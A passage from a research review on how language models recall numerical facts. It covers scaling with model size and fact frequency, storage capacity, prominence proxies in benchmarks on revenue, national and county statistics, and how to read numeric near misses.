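where b is a positive constant. More repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference. The ratio of signal to interference is f^b × √N, and its logarithm is b log f + ½ log N, which is why the formula adds the logarithms of frequency and size. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it keeps the score between 0 and 1, and they say that their data are consistent with this account without proving it.

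The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, with P in billions. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, on which OpenAlex lists about 1.22 million works, the calculation is

z = 1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19 ≈ 1.47

which gives a quality of 0.81. For "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with only 32 works, z falls to −0.64 and quality to 0.35. A model with 8 billion parameters would score 0.26 and 0.04 on the same topics.

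The coefficients also imply that a model ten times as large should do equally well on a topic about 1,600 times rarer (1.48/0.46 ≈ 3.2, and 10^3.2 ≈ 1,600). This probably overstates the effect of size alone, because larger models usually also train on more text. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural dropout topic, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the 10¹⁸ parameters that Kandpal and colleagues estimated, but the tasks are too different for one estimate to correct the other.

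The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points of this and topic frequency for the other 18. Within single families of models, such as Meta's Llama, Smith and colleagues report that it explains 74% to 94%. But each of those figures comes from only three to six models, and a line through three points can fit well by chance.

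Other results also support a link between exposure and recall. Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models. The real papers that Llama's 8-billion-parameter model recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the larger model recalled lesser-known papers. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different years.

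All of this concerns scholarly references, not table cells, and Smith and colleagues say that nobody has tested the formula on numerical facts. The two tasks differ considerably. Each model chose its own ten references, so it could pick the best-known works on a topic, whereas a model asked for a cricket score cannot choose which fact to recall. A topic with more publications also offers more real papers to name, even if each one appears no more often. A reference with the wrong year still earns partial credit, but a wrong score earns none.

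### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, first released in April 2026 and substantially revised in July, uses recall to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. Its 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of 200. Li assigned them using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly but the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong.

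In the revised version, Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, which suggests that facts are spread across the whole model.

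The close fit between model size and recall is partly a result of how Li chose the questions. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Li's reason was that such questions are often ambiguous, but the filter also favours questions on which larger models do better. Recall of obscure facts in general probably follows size less closely.

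The tiers help explain why Mallen and colleagues saw so little benefit from size on unpopular subjects. A tenfold increase in size added about 30 points in the fourth tier, but only 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. Among open models, recall of the most obscure facts has yet to rise steeply with size. Even the best models answered only 22% to 28% of the seventh tier, and some of those answers were probably guesses.

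Newer models were not clearly better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95% range is 0.33 points a month, so a gain of about four points a year is still possible. By contrast, small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can learn more efficient ways to reason but has to store each unrelated fact separately.

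The method gives only a rough estimate of a model's size, because a difference of eight points in accuracy changes the estimate by a factor of 3.2. The 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has the factual knowledge of an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

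The estimates are also sensitive to scoring. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the first version had raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and that about 9% of its questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Sturb and LawrenceC still found no improvement over time in any of their checks, including those with separate adjustments for each developer.

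### How much a model can store

A model might fail on a table because it has no room for it. Simple counting shows how much room a table needs. Suppose a table has F cells, each with V equally likely values, so that there are V^F possible tables. A model with W parameters that each hold b bits has at most 2^(bW) different settings. It can only be sure of storing any possible table if it has at least as many settings as there are tables, which means

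W ≥ F log₂V / b

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves this bound as part of a study of how networks store facts. The quantity log₂V measures, in bits, how hard a cell is to guess.

The value of b has to be measured. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models* (this is Yuanzhi Li, not the author of the probes), found that models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. One way to measure this is to train a model on invented biographies and work out how many bits of the randomly chosen details it has retained. In the version that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses, those details amount to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

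In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which has no patterns and so can only be memorised. Estimates therefore range from 2 to 4 bits partly because the tasks differ. For a table of a million cells, these estimates imply the following minimum model sizes.

| Type of cell | Bits per cell | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 4 bits each |
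|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket team total | 7 | 3.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Revenue to three significant figures | 10 | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| Five-digit population | 16.5 | 8.3 million | 4.1 million |

Even the largest of these is about 0.1% of a model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.001% of one with a trillion. The model must also learn the row labels, such as teams and dates, but they wouldn't raise these shares much. At 10 bits each, however, the 150 billion statistics from the 2010 US census would take up 375 to 750 billion parameters, although many of them are small counts or sums of others and would need less.

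Lack of space therefore can't explain why a large model fails to recall most of a table of a million cells. The capacity estimates measure how much a model can hold when it is trained to fill that capacity. In ordinary pretraining, the table competes with trillions of tokens of other text, and most of its cells may appear only once or twice. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they are full, then begin to generalise and memorise less of any particular text.

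### Famous subjects and rarely stated facts

An entity can appear often in training data while a particular fact about it appears rarely. Many web pages mention Bulgaria, for example, but very few report that it scored 125 against Cyprus. The frequency of a fact also differs from the frequency of an exact string, because a fact can be worded in many ways, and one row of a scorecard may be copied word for word across many websites.

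Recall depends more on how often the fact appears in training data than on how often the entity does. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with the number of documents naming a question's subject, and with the number naming its answer. Both correlations disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous subject or answer apparently helped only because famous things appear together more often. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that the number of passages naming both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than page views did.

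Merullo and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the models. They measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the step from a subject to its answer, such as from a country to its largest city. This correlated at 0.82 with how often the two appeared together, but only at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared and 0.59 with how often the answer did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula worked consistently for types of fact whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. Models often recall much rarer facts, so this figure isn't a threshold for recall.

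On Li's questions, recall rose less with fame for founding years than for names. For little-known institutions and places, with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For those with articles in 16 or more editions, the rates were 73% and 47%. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of texts, but few of them mention the year it opened. The better-known group has only 39 questions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

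The type of fact also matters. Models' recall of founding years was about 20 points better than fame would predict for academic journals, and about 31 points worse for towns and other places. Li suggests this is because every citation of an article names the journal and a year, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Citations often give a volume number too, so a model could work out when a journal began without memorising the date.

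There is less evidence on exact strings. *Memory Dial* (2026) divides passages into common, middling and rare, and finds that models predict the endings of common ones best. But it classifies passages by how common their tokens are, and text made of common tokens is easier to predict even without memorising it. Verbatim copies may also teach a model the wording without the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can often complete a passage it has seen but fail to answer a question about it. If a scorecard is copied to a hundred websites, a model may therefore learn to continue the row but still be unable to say how many runs Bulgaria made.

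## Well-known and obscure rows of the same table

When training data is secret, testers can't count how often a given company's revenue or county's population appears in it. They can still ask a model the same question about every row of a table and compare its accuracy with a *prominence proxy*, a measurable stand-in for exposure such as a company's market value. But large companies' figures are also easier to guess for reasons other than fame.

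### The revenue of 17,621 companies

In February 2025, Shah and colleagues asked language models for 197,011 annual revenue figures from 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022. Only the company's name and the financial year changed from question to question. They chose revenue because companies state it directly in their filings, so a model doesn't have to calculate anything. They counted a figure less than 10% off as a success and any other figure as a hallucination, and recorded replies that contained no number separately.

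Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, succeeded for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995. Different companies were listed in those two years, so Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis on 430 companies that were listed throughout the period, and accuracy was again higher for later years.

To measure the effect of size within each year, they fitted this formula:

log(odds of success) = α + β · log₁₀(market value) + year effect

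The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A tenfold larger market value multiplies them by e^β. For Llama-3-70B, β is 1.0091, so the factor is about 2.7. If the model has a 20% chance of success for a company worth $1 billion, it should have a 41% chance for one worth $10 billion and 65% for one worth $100 billion. The table converts the published coefficients for all four models.

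| Model | Odds of a right figure, all companies | Odds of a right figure, 430 long-lived companies | Odds of a wrong figure, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 2.3 | × 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 2.2 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 2.0 | × 1.1 |

GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on a sample of 8,600 questions. These three are now old, and today's larger models probably recall the revenue of more small companies.

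Shah and colleagues also tested measures of how much attention a company gets. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's number of shareholders on Robinhood, a trading app popular with amateur investors, raised the odds of success by 11% to 77%, depending on the model. The same increase in downloads of the company's official filings raised the odds by 6% to 11%. Attention from professional investors on Bloomberg terminals made almost no difference, at 1% to 2%. However, the Bloomberg score compares current interest in a company with interest over the previous month, so a company that is always in the news can score low even though training data about it has accumulated for years.

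### Why larger companies also draw more wrong figures

The last column of the table shows that models gave wrong figures, as well as right ones, more often for larger companies. Both can become more common if the model leaves fewer questions unanswered. In a hand-checked sample of 100 GPT replies about 2010, 15 contained no revenue figure.

Suppose that for companies of a certain size, Llama-3-70B gives the right figure 20% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time and no figure the other 50%. For companies ten times as large, the model's two factors give the second row below.

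| Companies | Right | Wrong | No figure | Wrong, as a share of figures given | Wrong, as a share of wrong and unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| Ten times larger | 41% | 34% | 25% | 46% | 58% |

The model gives slightly more wrong figures for the larger companies, but a figure it gives is more likely to be right. The starting percentages are invented, but with this model's coefficients, the share of given figures that are wrong falls whenever the starting share of all questions answered correctly is below about 70%.

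Shah and colleagues' hallucination measures obscure this. Their regression compares wrong figures with all other outcomes, so an unanswered question counts the same as a right answer. Their yearly hallucination rate, like the last column above, is the number of wrong figures divided by the number of wrong figures plus unanswered questions. It leaves out right answers, so a model that answered every question would score 100% in any year in which it made at least one mistake.

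They report that models hallucinate more in the same years that they are more often right. The yearly hallucination rate can rise this way simply because a model attempts more of the questions it can't answer correctly. Why a familiar name should encourage a model to answer is a separate problem. Someone who has just received a figure can't use the yearly rate to judge how likely that figure is to be wrong.

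### Figures that hardly change

Accepting answers within 10% of the true figure also favours companies with steady revenue. Suppose a large company's revenue grows by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a small company's grows by 10%, with a standard deviation of 40. If growth follows a bell curve, last year's revenue falls within 10% of this year's about 74% of the time for the large company and 19% of the time for the small one. A model that knew only last year's revenue for each would have 12 times the odds of success on the large company. Llama-3-70B's coefficient implies that a thousandfold difference in market value multiplies the odds by about 21, so steadier revenue could in principle explain much of the effect of size.

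Shah and colleagues rescored GPT-4o's answers with bands of 5% and 20% for another reason, but the results bear on this. Under the growth rates above, narrowing the band from 10% to 5% would roughly halve the large company's advantage, from 12 to 6. In fact, a tenfold larger market value multiplied the odds by 2.6 with the 5% band and by 2.5 with the 10% and 20% bands. This suggests that stability isn't the main cause, though it may contribute, since even a 5% band favours steady companies.

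The rescoring also suggests that many of GPT-4o's answers were rough estimates rather than exactly recalled figures. In the regression's reference year, the fitted chance of success for a company worth $1 billion is 3.4% with the 5% band, 6.8% with the 10% band and 12.2% with the 20% band. An exactly recalled figure would pass all three, so widening the band would add few successes if most answers were recalled that way. Instead, each doubling of the band roughly doubled the chance of success. The calculation covers only one of the 43 years, and recall may be better in others.

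Among the 430 long-lived companies, the coefficient for market value is 20% to 26% smaller than in the full set. This may be because stability explains part of the effect of size, and companies that have survived for 43 years probably differ less in stability. But they probably also differ less in how much people have written about them, which could shrink the coefficient too. A cleaner test would score only the years in which revenue changed by more than 20%, so that the previous year's figure would rarely count as correct.

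Shah and colleagues applied the same method to Spanish football, asking Llama-3-70B how many points a club earned in a given season. The 1,676 questions covered 167 clubs in the top two divisions from 1980 to 2020, and an answer within 5% counted as correct. They used a club's finishing position as a proxy for its prominence. Each place further down the table lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, so the odds were 2.8 times as high for the champions as for the club in 20th place.

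That difference may have little to do with fame. Clubs that finish higher have more points, and the tolerance band widens with the points total. For a club with 85 points, nine whole numbers count as right, from 81 to 89, compared with only five for a club with 40 points. The band also distorts comparisons over time. Spain gave two points for a win until 1995 and three afterwards, so older totals are lower and their bands narrower, which would make the model look worse on older seasons even if it remembered them equally well.

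The gap between the divisions is much better evidence. The odds of success were about 23 times as high in the top division as in the second, after allowing for position and year. Second-division clubs earn similar numbers of points, so the band can't explain a gap of that size, but newspapers and websites write far more about the top division.

### Statistics for countries

For official statistics, the rows are usually places. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, for about 200 countries each. They measured the error of an answer *a* against a true value *b* as

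|a − b| / max(a, b)

which runs from 0 for a perfect answer to nearly 1 for a wildly wrong one. The models date from 2023 and their average errors were large, from 0.32 for North America to 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. By income, the average was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. All 15 countries with the lowest errors were rich, and all 15 with the highest were poor.

Some of that gap probably comes from the statistics themselves. Nearly everyone in rich countries has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" for all of them and be almost exactly right. The same answer for a country where half the people have electricity has an error of 0.5. Small misses also produce large relative errors when the true number is small. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is again 0.5, whereas answering 8 tonnes instead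 of 7 gives an error of only 0.125. Emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps between groups of countries.

The answer key may also contribute to the gaps. Moayeri and colleagues averaged the latest three years of data, so a model that recalled one year's figure exactly could still miss. But they found similar gaps when they named a specific year. They also left out unanswered questions when they averaged the models' results, so a model that declined its hardest questions would seem more accurate.

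Part of the gap could also arise because statistics for poor countries are less reliable, with more estimates and more disagreement between sources. This is probably not the main cause, because searching the web nearly closed the gap for a model from the Canadian company Cohere. With search, its average error fell from 0.42 to 0.23 and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so the figures were evidently available for poor countries too.

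Error was only weakly related to a country's size. Its correlation was −0.14 with population and −0.19 with total economic output, compared with −0.40 with output per worker. A few giants such as China and India can dominate these correlations, so a logarithmic scale might have shown a stronger link. The World Bank was mentioned in 650 answers, sometimes as the source, but those answers were no more accurate than the rest, with an average error of 0.47.

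For a closer comparison, Afolabi and colleagues asked eight models the same 100 questions, mostly about population and health, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in NaijaFacts. In English, the models averaged 20% for Nigeria, 49% for the UK and 50% for the US. Grok 4.6 had the best English score for Nigeria, at 29%, while the three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the other two countries. Refusals count as wrong, so the scores may understate how much a model that often refuses can recall.

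They also asked every question in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the UK and US questions but by only 9 on the Nigerian ones, where accuracy in English was already lower. When the models read the Nigerian questions in a local language but answered in English, average accuracy changed by less than two points, so expressing the answer in Yorùbá or Hausa wasn't the main problem.

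Afolabi and colleagues use the US as a control for online prominence. The models did equally well on the US and the UK, although far more text online concerns the US, so they conclude that prominence can't explain the Nigerian gap. That conclusion is too strong, because extra exposure helps little once a model knows most of the facts it can learn, and the benefit could level off somewhere between Nigeria and the UK. Their own explanation is that Nigerian figures mostly appear in tables inside PDF reports rather than in ordinary prose. This is also about exposure, but to the figures rather than to the country.

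Timing may also explain part of the gap. The health survey behind 81 of the Nigerian questions dates from 2024, and its final report appeared in 2025. Two of the eight models are adaptations of Llama 3, whose original training data ended in 2023. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the survey's recency isn't the problem because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, scoring 9.2%. But that score comes from only three questions, asked of eight models in five languages, and amounts to 11 right answers out of 120.

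Claude Opus 5's results for all 54 African countries depend less on one survey. The model answered 26.0% of 5,358 statistical questions correctly, compared with 95.8% of questions on culture and 97.7% on politics. Most of that gap comes from the type of fact, since any country's capital is much easier to recall than its fertility rate. Across all three subjects, scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. For Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, the score was 36.0%, below the average of 40.1%, which again suggests that population is a weak guide to how well models recall facts about a country.

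### Counties and census tables

County tables come closer to providing the very obscure rows that a recall test needs. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) uses 34 measures, mostly from U.S. Census Bureau surveys, for 180 US counties, of which 60 are urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural. Half of its 6,120 questions ask for a number, such as the average commute, and an answer counts as right if it is less than 2% off.

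Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without search, at 12.8%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both scored 6.2%. But GPT-4.1 answered every question, and GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of them. If the scores are shares of all questions, about 16% of GPT-4o's answers were right, more than twice GPT-4.1's rate.

Even these low scores may overstate recall. One measure is the median year in which a county's homeowners moved in. Answers within 2% count as right, so if the correct year is 2008, any answer from about 1968 to 2048 passes. If all 34 measures appear equally often among the numerical questions, this one could account for 2.9 percentage points, nearly half of GPT-4.1's score. One small model scored 2.2% overall, so it either got some of these questions wrong or was asked fewer of them. Average household size is also easy to guess, because it is close to 2.5 in many counties.

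Other questions may be too hard to test recall at all. In the cricket test, a model with search got 89% of the questions right. On the county figures, GPT-4.1 reached only 15.5% with search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with or without it. Gao and colleagues describe a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini, but that matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When search helps so little, the questions may be unclear or the figures hard to find, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence about what the model remembers.

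Gao and colleagues used the rural and urban groups to choose counties but did not report numerical accuracy for each group, so their results can't show whether models know urban counties better. They also kept only the 681 counties with complete data, about a fifth of all US counties, which may have removed many of the most obscure ones.

*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a follow-up study, also combined census figures with questions from local news and social media. Models did better on urban areas when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media. The same cities can therefore look well known or poorly known depending on where the questions come from. For census figures, the study reports that models had serious problems with numbers in general, rather than an advantage for cities.

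Even a prominent country publishes obscure tables. Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) used 195 queries to ask models for specific statistics from data.gov.uk, the government's open data site, and concluded that the models lacked knowledge of the government's datasets. The models in NaijaFacts did much better on UK statistics, but those questions were about national indicators such as fertility rates, which news reports and encyclopedias repeat.

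Differences between places also appear in newer models. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) tested what models say about city venues and found that accuracy varied with a neighbourhood's education, income and population density. The hallucination rate fell from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% to 23.5% between two versions of Gemini Flash. The results suggest that newer models make fewer errors about places but still make some, although the paper tested venues rather than statistics.

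### Separating exposure from what comes with it

A proxy for prominence can fail because it measures attention to the wrong thing. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) compared models' accuracy with counts of a subject occurring together with the kind of fact in question, and with page views of the subject's article. Accuracy rose steadily with the counts but not with page views. Market value and population are even further removed from the text a model was trained on.

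How obscure a row looks can also depend on the language of the question. Most models in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) had error rates below 15% when asked for facts in English or French, but did worse in languages with less text online. If a tester asks only in English, a Japanese company may look obscure because most reports of its revenue are in Japanese. Asking in both English and the company's own language would show whether the model knows the figure in either.

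The quality of the source data can vary with prominence too. For counties with fewer than 65,000 people, the U.S. Census Bureau's main yearly survey relies on five years of responses. A "2022" figure for a small county therefore covers 2018 to 2022, while a large county also has a figure for 2022 alone. The small county's figure usually has a wider margin of error. This doesn't matter if the question specifies the exact table, but a question that just says "in 2022" doesn't make clear which figure the tester wants.

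A tester can allow for stability by calculating separate guessing rates for well-known and obscure rows. Suppose a model is right for 80% of large companies and 35% of small ones, and that repeating last year's revenue would succeed 74% and 19% of the time, as in the example above. The correction for guessing used on the cricket scores then gives estimated recall of (80 − 74)/(100 − 74), or 23%, for large companies and (35 − 19)/(100 − 19), or 20%, for small ones. The gap is 45 points in accuracy but only three in estimated recall. This assumes that the model knows last year's figure for every company, which is less likely for small ones. If it doesn't, their guessing rate is lower and the model must have recalled more than 20% of their figures.

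## What numeric near misses reveal

A *near miss* is a wrong number that is close to the true one or belongs in a neighbouring cell. A model that gives a company's 2022 revenue when asked for 2023 is wrong, but it has probably learned something about the company's accounts. A tester can look for such cases by comparing each wrong answer with other values in the source, though most matches have more than one explanation.

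| What the wrong number matches | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same row in an adjacent period | The model stored the figure but confused the date | The model used last year's figure as a guess, or the question left the fiscal year unclear |
| The same cell for a neighbouring entity | The model stored the figure under the wrong name | Coincidence, especially if many entities share a few values |
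| An earlier or later vintage | The model recalled a different published version | An estimate that landed nearby, since many revisions are small |
| The right digits at the wrong scale | The model recalled the figure but lost the unit, such as thousands or millions | The model misread the question, or the scoring program misread the answer |
| A rounded version of the true value | The model recalled a report that rounded the figure | An estimate, since people and models usually round those too |
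| The average of the group | An informed guess from the typical range | A blend of several stored figures |
| Nothing | Confabulation | Recall from a source the tester didn't check, or a mistake in a calculation |

### Another state's figure or the same state's old one

Coincidence is a bigger problem than it may seem. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about income limits for Medicaid and related programmes, which provide public health insurance to Americans on low incomes. The questions covered three limits in each of the 50 states and Washington, DC, for a total of 153 cells. Feng asked each question twice and counted an error only if the model gave the same wrong number both times.

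Claude's wrong answers matched another state's limit 37 times and GPT's did so 47 times, but many of these numbers had also belonged to the right state. For example, Claude gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41% of the federal poverty level, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. After Feng excluded matches with each state's own limits back to 2018, with and without a standard five-point allowance, only 10 of Claude's errors and 25 of GPT's still matched another state's limit. Excluding matches with any other number in the state's own rows of the source tables left 8 and 15.

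Some of the remaining matches may still be coincidences. Each limit takes only 30 to 36 distinct values across the country, and Feng accepted each value with or without the allowance, so perhaps 60 numbers would count as a match. If a guesser chose evenly among 200 plausible percentages, 30% of its guesses would match some state. GPT repeated 40 wrong numbers that fitted neither the state's own history nor a federal threshold, and 25 of them (63%) matched another state. But a guesser that favoured common values might match half the time, and it would then get at least 25 matches about one time in 13.

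If a model answers with another state's figure, it should also give that figure when asked about the other state. Feng found no significant tendency for correctly recalled limits to appear as wrong answers for other states, although the test could detect only a strong one. It is therefore unclear how many of these errors are real limits recalled for the wrong state.

### A worked example with revenue

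Suppose an invented company, Pellworth Tools, had revenue of $412 million in 2020, $434 million in 2021, $457 million in 2022, $498 million in 2023 and $521 million in 2024. A tester asks for the 2023 figure and the model answers $457 million.

If the model recalled the wrong year, we assume a 40% chance that it picked 2022, 40% for 2024 and 10% for each of the other two. If it estimated from the trend, growth of about 5.3% a year would give an estimate of $481 million, with a typical error of $24 million. If it made the number up, we assume that every whole number from 100 to 999 was equally likely. The table gives the probability of three possible answers under each process.

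| Answer ($ million) | Recalled another year | Estimated from the trend | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 480 | 0% | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| 730 | 0% | About 0% | 0.11% |

A model that recalled another year's figure is about 40 times as likely to answer 457 as one that estimated from the trend, and 360 times as likely as one that made the number up. A tester who considered all three explanations equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of recall at 97%.

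However, the model might have stored only the 2022 figure and given it as a best guess for 2023. It would then answer 457 every time, so this one answer doesn't show whether the model was guessing or had mixed up the years. More errors could show this, because a model that carries old figures forward will give figures from earlier years, whereas one that mixes up years should give figures from later years about as often. In both cases, the model has stored a true figure from the company's accounts.

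A wide tolerance band would hide all of this. Under Shah and colleagues' 10% band, any answer from 449 to 547 counts as correct. That range includes the figures for 2022 and 2024, the trend estimate and 11% of the made-up numbers, so a tester who got one of these answers would have no reason to look further.

A single match is also less convincing if the tester found it by searching a long list of errors. In this example, a trend estimate equals the figure for one of the two adjacent years about 1.4% of the time. If that rate is typical, ten errors from ten different companies would include two or more matches by chance less than 1% of the time. If 30% of the errors really came from adjacent years, there would be at least two matches nearly 90% of the time.

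Rounding makes the pattern much harder to detect. If the model answers to the nearest $10 million, the chance of a coincidental match rises to about 14%. The tester would then need about 30 errors, at least ten of them matches, to be as confident.

These rates depend on assumptions about growth, so a safer way to measure coincidence is a *shuffled-row baseline*. The tester compares each wrong answer with the adjacent years of a different company of similar size. Suppose 22 of 100 wrong answers match an adjacent year in their own row, but only three match one in the other company's row. Coincidence then explains about three of the 22. The companies must be similar in size because a small company's revenue would almost never match a large company's, which would make the chance rate look too low.

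A model's estimates land near the company's own figures and sometimes match one exactly, so shuffling doesn't rule them out. The tester should also count answers that miss an adjacent year's figure by $1 million or $2 million. If exact matches are far more common than these near misses, estimation can't explain the exact matches. Kotawala's NumLeak reports adjacent-month errors without this comparison.

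### Smoothed figures for the US economy

A model's wrong answers can also fall between two true figures. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for four quarterly US economic series going back to the 1940s: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, growth in real gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) and growth in industrial production. The model, released in 2024, had no access to search. The researchers told it to reason step by step and give a single number, which a second model extracted. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

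The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. This measure resembles an average error but gives more weight to large misses.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

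The model's figures for recent unemployment and inflation were nearly exact. Its GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. Its errors were larger for earlier decades, which could mean weaker recall. But Crane and colleagues point out that the economy was also more volatile then, so the same method of estimating would have produced larger errors.

The government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's GDP growth and later revises it, and Crane and colleagues found that the model's answers mixed the two figures. For 1980 to 2019, they asked for each figure separately and calculated which weighted average of the two best matched the answers. When they asked for the revised figure, the best match put 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, it put 66% on the first estimate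 and 34% on the revised figure. If growth was first published as 2% and later revised to 4%, the model would therefore tend to answer about 3.2% when asked for the revised figure and 2.7% when asked for the first estimate.

Crane and colleagues call this smoothing across vintages, but the model may not have blended anything. They averaged ten answers, so the model could have recalled the first estimate on some attempts and the revised figure on others. It could also have recalled neither. Both figures measure the same economy, so an estimate based on general knowledge of a boom or recession would correlate with both. The weighted averages typically missed the model's answers by about 1.4 points, a gap large enough to be consistent with such estimates. The weights did shift when the prompt changed, which is the best evidence that the model knew something about the separate vintages.

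The other kind of smoothing is across reference periods, where growth in one quarter affects the answer for another. To test for it, the researchers asked for the first estimate of growth in a quarter and told the model not to use any later data. They then compared two quantities:

error this quarter = actual growth − model's answer

surprise next quarter = actual growth next quarter − forecast made this quarter

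The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. If those forecasts used the available information well, next quarter's surprise should not correlate with the model's error this quarter, unless the model drew on later data.

A simple comparison found no relationship. Crane and colleagues then controlled for the forecast and for growth in the current and previous two quarters. The coefficient on the surprise was −0.27 for 1960 to 1989 and −0.16 for 1990 to 2024 excluding the pandemic year of 2020, and both were statistically significant. Over the whole period with 2020 included, it was close to zero. A coefficient of −0.16 means that if growth next quarter beats the forecast by three points, the model's answer for this quarter is about half a point higher. The researchers call this preliminary evidence.

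The same regressions show that the model's answers were flatter than actual growth. With the other variables held constant, an extra point of actual growth raised the model's answer by only about 0.2 points before 1990 and 0.5 points afterwards. A model that confused one quarter with the next would give answers as volatile as the real series, so this looks more like averaging or informed guessing. Someone who remembered only that the economy recovered strongly in 1983 would also give answers influenced by later quarters, without remembering a figure for any of them.

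In one response in Crane and colleagues' slides, the model was plainly estimating. Asked for growth in the last quarter of 1945, it wrote that quarterly growth rates were not widely used at the time, discussed the end of the war, gave a range of −2% to −5% and answered −3.5%.

The prompt may have encouraged such estimates. Kotawala found that step-by-step reasoning made a later Claude model worse at recalling market returns. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for GDP growth without telling it to reason first, and its average error for 1990 to 2023 was only 0.15 points. They appear to have used growth over a full year, which varies less than quarterly growth, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

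Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify when statistics came out. For early January 2015, it answered confidently that the December jobs report had already appeared. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, which was 2 January, but that month it was released on the 9th. The model had apparently applied the usual rule instead of recalling the date. The researchers checked 13 indicators over 60 weeks. On 20.2% of days, more than half of the model's answers for at least one indicator cited figures that were not yet public.

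### Apple's share price and stock splits

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the month-end share prices of seven large technology companies. For Apple from 1990 to September 2023, its answers missed by 36.4% on average. The signed errors averaged −35.1%, so nearly all of the error came from answers that were too low, whereas ordinary guesses would miss in both directions.

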